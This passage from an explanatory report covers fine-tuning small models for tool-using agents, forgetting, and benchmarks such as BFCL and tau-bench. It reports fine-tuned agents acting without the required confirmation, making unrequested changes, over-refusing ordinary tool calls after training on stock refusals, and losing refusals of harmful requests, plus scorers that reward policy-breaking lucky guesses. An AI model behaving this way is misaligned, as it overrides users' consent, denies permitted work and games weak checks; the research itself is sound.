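| Guesses the right dish and refunds it without asking | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Refunds the whole order | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Promises a refund but never issues it | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the database-only scorer, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and training encourages the lucky guess as strongly as the correct procedure. With the stricter scorer, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so training encourages only the first attempt. The model learns whatever the scorer rewards, so a company that leaves a rule out of the scorer may train its agent to break that rule.

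Giving a whole attempt one score also fails to separate its good steps from its bad ones. The third attempt looked up the order correctly before it went wrong, and training discourages that lookup along with the refund. The effect averages out only because other attempts made the same lookup. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that when attempts run to thousands of tokens, a model learns about a thousandth as much information per token from reinforcement learning as from supervised training. The model has so little new information to store that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

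If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is a serious problem for a weak model. In the service tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B completed 5.65% of attempts, and the mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.70%. If every task were equally hard, only about 21% of the smaller model's groups of four would contain both a success and a failure, compared with 87% of the larger model's. In practice some tasks are much harder than others, which lowers both figures. Developers therefore usually fine-tune a small model on examples first, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

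### Forgetting

A model can lose old abilities as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model trained to handle refunds can lose the ability to write poetry without harm, but it still needs to be able to follow a revised policy, use a new tool and answer unusual questions.

Training a model for one job can make it much worse at other tasks. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning cut scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), training for tool use lowered a Gemma model's score on 100 general questions from 84% to 67%, and a Qwen3 model's from 75% to 46%.

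The mathematics specialist Goedel, which did well in the comparison of theorem provers, lost even more. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, found that its accuracy at tool calls had dropped from 89.4% to almost zero after training on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. They then trained it on just 100 examples of searching a library of theorems, and its accuracy on general tool calls rose to 83.8%, so most of the ability was evidently still there. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar loss and recovery in an 8-billion-parameter model. Training it on company documents cut its score for following instructions from 85% to 45%. When ordinary chat was mixed into the training, the score fell only to 79%, and a round of distillation, with the original model as the teacher, brought it back to 83%.

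Researchers disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning has to erode a model's old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science and tool use with dozens of settings. They found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning for the same gain on the new task. They argue that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, which keeps it close to its original behaviour, while training on outside examples can move it arbitrarily far away. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using models of up to 8 billion parameters.

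Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran parts of this line of work and attributed the forgetting to the training settings. On tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the gain in the new skill by 1.03 points, or about one of the 97 test cases, but preserved 9.27 points on old skills. With tuned settings, supervised fine-tuning also matched reinforcement learning in the experiment where Chen and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting. On bar-exam questions, however, self-distillation still did better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. A company can at least avoid the worst losses by testing old skills while it chooses its settings. Joshi and colleagues chose the same settings with three benchmarks of old skills as with all nine.

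The evidence that LoRA prevents forgetting is poor, although it has a reputation for doing so because it leaves the original parameters untouched. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings, but compared it only with five other lightweight methods. Comparisons with full fine-tuning are less favourable to LoRA. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), both methods learned 168 new answers on a general-knowledge test, while LoRA lost 176 old ones and full fine-tuning lost 188. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), LoRA lost 6.0 points on unrelated tests and full fine-tuning lost 4.7. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA learned less and forgot more, but it used one low learning rate for every method, which probably put LoRA at a disadvantage.

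Marek and colleagues had more success with replay, which mixes old material into the new training. The original training data are rarely public, so they had the model generate text to use instead and penalised any change in its predictions on that text. This nearly eliminated forgetting when they taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a language for designing chips.

They also found that training a small model on enormous amounts of text, which developers do to make it as capable as possible, can leave it little capacity to learn more. A tiny model that had already seen 17,000 tokens per parameter could not improve its Spanish without losing English, while a model of the same size with less training could. The models in that experiment had only 6 million parameters, so the effect may be weaker at 8 billion, but Joshi and colleagues still saw severe forgetting at 14 billion with aggressive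 settings.

Reinforcement learning also causes some forgetting, even of what the model learned earlier in the same training. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model kept improving on some of its math training problems while getting worse at others, which limited its average score. Training again on earlier problems reduced the forgetting.

### Weakened safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo this even when the new examples are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 points. A Llama model that had refused to help rob a bank began to write a plan after training on 1,600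 examples of following general instructions. It still refused when it was instead given the same amount of training on mathematics problems.

Training on a narrow task was usually safer than training on general instructions, with one exception among the models tested. But a set of programming instructions weakened refusal in 15 of 21 versions trained with LoRA. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA in the two models trained both ways.

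The weakened models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity. At the end of the request, the classifier separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions. The difference between them had shrunk only at the point where the model begins its answer. A repair may therefore only need to restore the model's tendency to refuse, without teaching it again what is harmful.

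The risks are greater with agents because they can act. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on harmless web tasks, then tested them on ordinary and harmful ones.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
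| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

On web tasks, only Llama became less willing to refuse after training. The other two had hardly refused anything before, so they probably did more harm because they had become better at web tasks in general. On coding tasks, all three refused less after training, as did the proprietary GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Starting every reply with "I can't" made the Llama agent refuse all the harmful web tasks, but it also halved its success at ordinary ones. Prefixes found by automated search lowered performance much less, by about 1.8% on average.

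The choice of teacher, the model that generates the training data, can also matter. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that agents' misbehaviour after fine-tuning depended on which teacher was used, and that removing harmful actions from the data didn't fix it. None of the models did worse on a standard test of general knowledge, so a company that checked only for forgetting would have missed the problem.

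### Dependence on a stronger model

Most training recipes still rely on a stronger model. It may write the examples, score the tokens produced by the model being trained (the student), or judge qualities that a program can't check, such as whether a reply answered the customer's question. Supervised fine-tuning needs examples from a person or model that can already do the job, while reinforcement learning needs a student that sometimes succeeds at it. People are slow to produce examples for agents by hand, because each one is a whole conversation with working tools.

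A good automatic check can replace part of the teacher's role. Chung and colleagues had no model that could both search for theorems and write valid proofs, so they used a general model to search and Goedel to write the proofs. A proof checker accepted 21% of the results, compared with 0.46% when the general model did both. After further filtering, they had 18,000 good examples without using a frontier model. Customer service rarely has a check as exact as a proof checker.

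The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek and other developers train several specialists from one base model, then distil them into a single model of the same size. A company with one small model and no specialists has to find a teacher elsewhere. The strongest teacher may not be the best one, because the student also has to be able to learn from it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on examples from a Qwen model worked better for another Qwen model than for a Gemma model, which lost far more of its existing abilities.

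Training a small model requires little use of a frontier model. At the prices in the refund example, GPT-5.5 would write 10,000 training conversations for about $1,400, while handling a million refunds itself would cost about $140,000. Writing new examples after each policy change would add little to the training cost. Checking live work would require much more frontier use. If the frontier model also read every finished conversation once, it would run once per refund instead of four times, so the company would still pay for about a quarter of its former frontier use.

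## Controlled tests of single tool calls

The easiest way to check whether specialised training has worked is to test one tool call at a time. The tester gives the model a request and a list of functions, then compares the model's call with a known correct one. Small models do well on these tests and have sometimes outscored frontier models, though part of that success comes from how the tests work.

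### How a call is written and graded

The harness describes each function to the model in a declaration containing the function's name, its purpose and a schema (a list of its parameters and their types). A refund function might require an order number and an amount, and accept an optional reason. To call it, the model writes these details in an agreed format, usually JSON, a common notation for structured data. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways of handling declarations and calls. In native mode, the server that runs the model translates declarations into the model's own format and translates the model's calls back. In prompted mode, the harness puts the declarations in the input as ordinary text and searches the model's reply for a call.

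The model can choose the wrong function or arguments, or break the schema by leaving out a required order number or inventing a parameter. When no function fits, the model should reply in plain text, for instance if a customer asks when a restaurant opens and the only functions look up orders and issue refunds.

Strict grading can lower a score considerably. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) scored one small model at 76.5% when every argument had to match the reference exactly, and at 100% when they let it omit two yes-or-no settings that the phone fills in by default.

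### The Berkeley leaderboard

Most developers report results on the benchmark described in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Its grader parses each call into a syntax tree, a diagram of the function and its arguments, and compares the tree with the reference, so differences in spacing don't matter and the grader doesn't have to run the function. EvalScope, a testing tool, lists the task groups in version 4 and their weights.

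| Group | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live | Make one or more calls, using functions that the benchmark's makers prepared | 10% |
| Live | The same, using functions and requests from real users | 10% |
| Hallucination | Make no call when no function fits | 10% |
| Multi-turn | Work through a conversation, sometimes with a function or a detail missing | 30% |
| Agentic | Search the web, and store and retrieve memories | 40% |

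A model that passed every single-turn case and failed everything else would score 30 out of 100 on BFCL version 4. Many papers report only the single-turn groups, so two "BFCL scores" may measure different things. The Decoder reports that Alibaba's mid-sized Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 72.2 on the full version 4 benchmark, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, neither of which was its maker's strongest model.

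Even among large models, a newer model can score lower than an older one on single-turn tests. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models on 309 single-turn cases. With JSON calls, Claude Opus 4.8 got 84.8% right, GPT-4o from 2024 got 81.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 2026 got 72.2%, with margins of error of four or five points. When the models wrote short Python programs instead, Sol rose to 82.8%. GPT-4o fell to 55.0% because it kept writing the code for a line break where the program needed an actual line break, which crashed the programs. OpenAI's models surely didn't get worse at understanding requests between 2024 and 2026, so at this level the scores probably depend more on how well a model's habits fit the test's format than on its capability.

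### A 4-billion-parameter model against frontier models

*Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for small models. They propose using a small model that reasons before it answers for tool calls, and a larger model for the conversation. They tested only the tool calls, on the single-turn groups of version 3. The table shows the average of the four categories in each group.

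| Model and mode | Non-live | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the researchers' prompt | 94.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, native | 88.6% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, native | 88.7% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2, native | 81.9% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, native | 65.4% | 67.9% |

The top row overstates the small model's lead. Taheri and colleagues refined their prompt by testing it repeatedly on BFCL. The prompt tells the model to copy the format of any example values in a function's description, so the model writes "Paris, France" rather than "Paris". In the simplest non-live category, the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's score from 75.3% to 96.0%. The three frontier models scored between 66% and 73% in that category without the prompt, and would probably have gained from the same instruction.

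In the native rows, which make a fairer comparison, the small model still ties with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the non-live group, trails it by about three points on the live group and easily beats the other two models. The live averages are less reliable because two of the four categories contain only 16 and 24 cases. Format affects these results too. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 84.5% when it had to pick one function from several, but 0.0% in every category that needed several calls at once.

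Taheri and colleagues also tested how accurate the models remain after compression, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on a phone or laptop. Qwen3-4B shrank from 8.0 to 2.5 gigabytes and lost only 0.6 points on the non-live group. Gemma-3 12B averaged 91.7% before compression and 92.0% after on the three categories that have compressed results. They conclude that compression reduces accuracy far more in models that don't reason, and report that Gemma fell from 91.3% to 69.0%, but their average mistakenly counts the missing fourth category as zero. Some of the smallest models did lose accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B with its reasoning turned off dropped from 62.3% to 16.8%.

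### A 350-million-parameter model on ToolBench

In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a much smaller model, OPT-350M, which Meta released in 2022. They used 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a collection of tasks built on more than 16,000 real web services. The fine-tuned model passed 77.55% of ToolBench's 1,100 test requests, compared with 26.00% for ChatGPT and 2.73% for Claude. Two versions of ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, passed 30.18% and 16.27%.

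Jhandi and colleagues conclude that targeted training matters more than size, but they compared a small model trained in the benchmark's own format (a thought, an action and the action's input at each step) with ChatGPT and Claude, older general models that had no ToolBench training. Claude's score of 2.73% suggests that it had trouble with the format or the set-up, since even a weak chat model can usually look something up. The paper doesn't test a frontier model from 2025 or a larger model with the same training, and it gives no score for OPT-350M before training.

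ToolLLaMA's score makes the result harder to explain. Jhandi and colleagues describe all their baselines as models trained on broad, general data, but ToolLLaMA is a Llama model fine-tuned on ToolBench. It has 20 times as many parameters as the small model and was trained on data from the same source, yet it scored less than half as much. Neither size nor specialisation can account for that gap, but the grading might. ChatGPT judged each written solution and nobody had to run the calls, so a convincing account of a call that would have failed could still pass. The small model also did about as well on the hardest category (80.0%) as on the easiest ones, while ChatGPT's score fell from 33.0% to 5.0%.

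The authors acknowledge that the "tight coupling between training data and evaluation metrics" makes performance on new tools uncertain. Their experiment shows that a tiny model can learn to produce one format convincingly, but it is weak evidence that such a model could replace a frontier model.

### FunctionGemma before and after tuning

In its *FunctionGemma* announcement, Google presents the 270-million-parameter model, made for phones and other small devices, as a base for further training by developers who need a fixed set of actions. Google suggests passing harder requests to a larger model. Further training raised FunctionGemma's accuracy on Google's own test of phone actions from 58% to 85%.

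Rezagholizadeh and Samiee repeated that test and added their own test of 15 functions, such as making calls, changing the screen's brightness and opening apps. They also trained two new versions. The scores below count only exact matches.

| Version of FunctionGemma | Google's phone actions | The 15 added functions |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| Google's tuned version | 90.3% | 17.2% |
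| Tuned on the added functions only | 60.2% | 76.5% |
| Tuned on both sets | 82.3% | 76.5% |

Google's tuning made the model much better at the actions it covered but worse at others. On the added functions, the tuned version named the right function 35.0% of the time, down from 48.8% before tuning. The researchers suspect that it had become too likely to make the calls it was trained on, such as opening the Wi-Fi settings. Training on both sets fixed most of the problem but lowered the score on Google's actions by eight points.

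These are good results for such a small model, but the test conditions were easy. A stronger model wrote the requests for the 15 functions, and the training and test examples appear to be a random 90/10 split of the same collection, so real users may phrase requests in ways not found in either set. The model is also slow for its size, taking about 13 seconds to handle one request in the researchers' demonstration app on a Google Pixel 8 Pro.

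Tuning can also teach a model a company preference that general training would not cover. Google's *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* gives the example of an employee who asks about the travel policy. An untuned model might search the web, although the company wants it to search internal documents.

### Constrained decoding and valid mistakes

Developers can prevent malformed calls without any training. In constrained decoding, software works out from the schema which tokens could come next in a valid output and blocks the rest. If A is the set of permitted tokens, the probability of each token y in A becomes

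π′(y) = π(y) ÷ (sum of π over all tokens in A)

and every other token gets a probability of zero. After the opening of a refund call, for instance, only a parameter of that function can follow, and the value of the amount has to be a number. The model can no longer misspell a function or leave a bracket open. The FunctionGemma scores above did not have this help.

The method only removes options, and it can remove the right one. Suppose the customer hasn't yet said which dish was missing, and the harness insists on a tool call. Treating each output as a single choice for simplicity, the probabilities might change like this:

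| Output | Without the constraint | With a call required |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which dish was missing | 90% | 0% |
| Issue the refund | 8% | 80% |
| Look up the order again | 2% | 20% |

The model gave asking a question a probability close to 1, but the constraint made a refund the likely output. A well-designed harness also allows plain-text replies, but the model then has to choose correctly when to use them.

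Training can easily damage a model's judgement about when to call a tool. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B partly on public examples of tool use, many of which contained stock refusals. The model looked perfect on their own tests, but its score on BFCL's non-live calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4% because it had learned not to call tools. Filtering out the refusals brought the score back to 84.8%. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the opposite problem, a model that called tools too readily. Its developers added tool declarations to training conversations that didn't need a tool, and their 8-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its predecessor's score for declining to call one.

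A call can also satisfy the schema and still do harm. Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office and labelled each tool by its effect, such as reading data, changing it, or doing something irreversible like sending an email. They instructed the model to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times on one set of test tasks. A schema check can't detect the missing confirmation, because the schema doesn't record whether the user has agreed.

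Fine-tuning raised the share of tasks completed from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools the model had never seen. The model's habit of asking for confirmation before acting carried over less well, because it was tied to the names of particular tools and much of it was lost when the names changed. A company that relies on a small model for refunds would be wise to enforce confirmation in the harness.

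### How the interface changes the gap

Tests of single calls use a fixed list of functions, but a company chooses what its agent can call. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave models 729 office tasks on three business platforms. Some agents had curated tools (a set list of ready-made functions), some used a web browser, and some wrote their own commands in a terminal. Most tasks needed only a handful of requests to the platform, and a program checked the result. The researchers, who work at the software company ServiceNow, compared two mid-sized general models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, with the frontier model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of tasks completed overall and on ERPNext, one of the three platforms.

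| Tasks and interface | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen-3.6-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 729, curated tools | 23.4% | 31.9% | 37.1% |
| All 729, browser | 25.0% | 34.8% | 68.9% |
| All 729, terminal | 46.1% | 54.5% | 77.5% |
| ERPNext, curated tools | 30.4% | 48.3% | 62.8% |
| ERPNext, browser | 22.7% | 34.3% | 65.2% |
| ERPNext, terminal | 36.7% | 56.0% | 73.9% |

Over all the tasks, Qwen trailed Gemini by 5.2 points with curated tools, 34.1 in the browser and 23.0 in the terminal. Gemma trailed by 13.7, 43.9 and 31.4. The gaps were probably smaller with curated tools partly because these save a weak model from having to work out how a platform's interface operates. They may also have been smaller because the tools lacked functions that many tasks required. On the ServiceNow platform, 210 of the 330 tasks needed something that no tool offered, such as ordering from a catalogue, and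 this lowered every model's score.

ERPNext gives a cleaner comparison because its tools covered all but ten of its 207 tasks. Qwen trailed by 14.5 points there with curated tools and 17.9 in the terminal, and Gemma trailed by 32.4 and 37.2. Curated tools therefore narrowed the gap by three to five points compared with the terminal, whereas they had appeared to narrow it by nearly 18 across all the tasks. The browser was still by far the worst choice for the smaller models.

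The smaller models also completed more tasks in the terminal than with curated tools on every platform. Much of the benefit may come from being able to send any request. With a single function that allowed this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of all tasks, compared with 32.9% with the curated tools. However, the researchers tried that function only with Claude models.

In the terminal, a task cost 5.8 cents with Qwen and about 9 cents with Gemini, the frontier model. By the earlier formula, Gemini is still cheaper overall if a failure costs more than about 14 cents, as almost any failed office task would. However, neither smaller model was trained specifically for these platforms, and such training might narrow the gap.

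### What a single-call score predicts

A company with one call site and a fixed list of functions can learn a lot from a single-call test if the test uses its own functions and real requests. A model that does badly on that test won't do the job. A good score on a public benchmark is weaker evidence, especially if the developer trained for that benchmark. *GenesisFunc* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose training data used BFCL's own tools. The model beat the previous best open specialist on BFCL by a few per cent, but large proprietary models such as GPT-4o kept a clear lead on two outside benchmarks.

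Single-call scores are a poor guide to whole conversations. Kovalenko and Redchych found that Qwen3-4B scored 88.0% on BFCL's non-live calls and 21.9% on its multi-turn tasks, and their training raised the multi-turn score only to 26.6%. Errors that compound over many calls explain part of the drop. In multi-turn tasks, the model also has to notice when the user has left out a detail and keep track of what it has already changed.

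Frontier models also do worse in conversations than on single calls, but the drop is much smaller. In Li and colleagues' simulated service tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded nearly twelve times as often as Qwen3.5-9B did before specialised training. A gap that large would have been hard to predict from the single-call results, where a model half the size of Qwen3.5-9B tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

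## Tests with simulated customers

Testing a model on a whole conversation requires a customer, but real customers are expensive and don't behave the same way each time. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, uses a language model as the customer in its *τ-bench* test. Other developers have widely adopted the test and its successors, and a τ-bench score is now the usual evidence that a model can do service work.

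### How τ-bench works

Each task starts with an instruction that only the simulated customer can see. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent sees a written policy, its tools and the customer's messages. In the 115 online shop tasks, it has 15 tools, seven of which change the database. In the 50 airline tasks, it has 13 tools, including six that change the database.

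The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis can't have both. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the return is the only correct outcome. When the conversation ends, a program calculates

reward = r(action) × r(output)

where r(action) is 1 if the database exactly matches the correct final state, and r(output) is 1 if the agent's messages contain both amounts. The agent can word its messages as it likes. A missing call, a wrong argument or an extra change to the database scores zero. However, an agent that makes the right return without asking Davis to confirm it still gets full marks, although the policy forbids that.

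The test's makers ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and rewrote instructions that proved ambiguous. But Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a university leaderboard, lists wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, and accuracy generally rose across models. Scores on the original airline tasks are therefore unreliable.

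In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Sierra's researchers didn't test small models because they thought the tasks were too hard for them. They also removed the policy from the agent's input as a test. On the airline tasks, this lowered GPT-4o's score by 22.4 points but the weaker GPT-3.5's by only 1.2, so GPT-3.5 had apparently made little use of the policy. A weak model can complete some tasks using common sense, but it needs the policy for rules such as how many free bags a gold member gets.

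### Newer versions and current scores

τ²-bench, from 2025, added technical support for a telephone company. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer has tools too, so the agent sometimes has to get the customer to do something instead of doing it itself. In March 2026, the maintainers of *τ-bench* released τ³-bench, which corrected the older tasks and added voice calls and a bank. The bank's agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents, and some of its tools appear only there. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a banking task takes 9.5 tool calls on average and as many as 33.

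The telecom tasks no longer separate good models. A mid-sized model, JT-35B-Flash, leads Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* with 99.1%, and the next two models are within half a point. The shop and airline tasks are close to saturated, since frontier models routinely pass 80%. The banking tasks are much harder. The best score in March 2026 was 25.5%, and it rose only to about 40% when the researchers supplied the right documents. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% while searching for the documents itself. By December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind.

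A τ-bench score means little unless the developer names the version. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, at 94.7% on telecom tasks, 76.7% on airline tasks, 69.9% on shop tasks and 38.1% on bank tasks.

On the older tasks, mid-sized models are not far behind large ones. Codesota's *Tau2-Bench* lists Qwen3.5 at 86.7% with 397 billion parameters and at 81.2% with 35 billion, of which only 3 billion are active. Small models do much worse. The results below are from Wizwand's *Agentic Performance on TAU-2 Bench* and date from January 2026. SynthAgent is a pair of models trained for agent work, and the Qwen3 models are general-purpose.

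| Model | Airline | Telecom | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthAgent-8B | 34.5% | 38.2% | 57.2% |
| SynthAgent-14B | 40.0% | 44.7% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 25.4% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.5% | 27.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 37.7% | 68.0% |

The 8-billion-parameter specialist beat a general model four times its size by 11 to 13 points in every domain. It also matched a model about 30 times its size on telecom, but not in the other two domains. This is a strong result for specialised training, but the small model still scored far below frontier models. Part of that gap may be because the SynthAgent models answered without reasoning, which makes a big difference on these tasks. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports scores of about 85% for the best reasoning models and 54% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason. The best voice agents reached 67% in April 2026.

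The test by Li and colleagues has the same design but is harder, and a newer small model failed most attempts at it even after specialised training. In this test, the simulated customer can supply only facts that belong to the task, and a tool may carry out an action that the policy forbids.

### How one wrong call spoils a conversation

The shop's exchange tool works only once per order, and the policy requires the agent to collect all the items before using it. In one conversation, a customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items". GPT-4o exchanged one of them straight away, so it could not exchange the other. The call had a valid format and specified the customer's order and an item the customer did want to exchange, so a test of single calls might well have marked it correct.

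Small differences in accuracy per call compound over a long conversation. If each call is right with probability q, independently of the others, all m calls are right with probability q^m.

| Accuracy per call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls | 33 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 51% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 72% |

A one-point difference in accuracy per call, which is within the margin of error of many single-call tests, becomes a 15-point difference in the share of 20-call conversations completed. To complete 90% of 20-call conversations, a model would need to get about 99.5% of its calls right.

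Real errors aren't independent, and the formula is usually too pessimistic. An agent that mistypes an order number in a lookup gets an error message and can try again. Errors also cluster, because a model that misreads the policy may make five wrong calls in one conversation and none in the next four. Calls that change the database are more dangerous because the agent often can't undo them, and GPT-4o did worse on shop tasks that needed more such calls.

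An agent can also fail by doing too much. Sierra found that many models made all the right changes in a banking task but then added another, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer had only asked for a new card. Of 36 failed shop conversations that researchers attributed to GPT-4o, 55% involved a wrong argument in a tool call or wrong information for the customer, 25% a wrong decision under the policy, and 19% a request the agent only partly completed.

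### Measuring success on every attempt

For a single task, pass^k is p^k, but nobody knows p, the chance of success on one attempt. A tester therefore runs the task n times and counts the successes, c. *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If a model succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, pass^4 for that task is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%.

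Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but this shortcut overestimates the chance of repeated success on average. If a model completes a task half the time, its true chance of succeeding on both of two tries is 25%. The observed rate over two tries will be 100% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 0% otherwise, so its square averages 37.5%.

Another mistake is to estimate pass^k by raising the average success rate over all tasks to the power k. Suppose a model always completes half of the tasks and completes each of the others 60% of the time. Its average is 80%, and 0.8^4 is 41%. But its actual pass^4 is 56%, with 50% coming from the easy half and about 6% (0.5 × 0.6^4) from the hard half. The more the tasks differ in difficulty for a model, the further its pass^k rises above this estimate. GPT-4o averaged 61.2% in the shop, which would give a pass^8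 of 2% if every task were equally hard for it. Its actual pass^8 was just under 25%, so it could do some tasks reliably.

The agent gets only one attempt at each customer's request, so its average success rate measures how many customers it fails. Pass^k indicates whether those failures are predictable. If pass^k stays close to the average, the same kinds of request fail every time, and the company can send those to a person or a stronger model. If pass^k falls far below the average, almost any request might fail, and there is no obvious group to send elsewhere.

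### Whether smaller models are less consistent

The most relevant comparison is unfavourable to smaller models. In tests by Li and colleagues, the mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B, which had no extra training, fell to about a fifth of its average score when a task counted only if the model succeeded on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 kept 71% of its average.

Other results don't fit a simple rule about size. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran models eight times on auditing tasks. Some of the results are below.

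| Model | One attempt | All of four | All of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 50% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 18% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 17% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 19% | 18% |

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, started level with GLM-5.2 but ended with no task it had completed every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, started 16 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol and finished level with it. A high parameter count doesn't guarantee consistency, although none of these models is known to be small.

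Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that a larger model knows more ways to do a task and so varies more between runs. But their measure of consistent outcomes gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on that task, so a model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. In Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent that completed 32.1% of attempts scored 0.69 for consistent outcomes, and one that completed 80.8% scored 0.65. The weaker agent was consistent largely because it kept failing the same tasks. With five runs per task, those figures imply that it would succeed twice in a row at the same task about 22% of the time, compared with about 70% for the stronger agent.

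Customers also phrase the same request in different ways. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six versions of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones changed their answers less when the question was reworded. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found no such pattern among ten models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The Qwen3 comparison is better evidence about the effect of size because its models come from one family. In a mixed group, differences in training could easily hide that effect. Both studies used fixed questions and gave the models no tools.

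Smaller models probably lose more, mainly because they are weaker at the task and so have fewer requests they can handle every time. Specialised training might fix this for the requests it covers, but there is little evidence either way because developers of small specialised models mostly publish average scores.

### Fine-tuned small models on bank customers' questions

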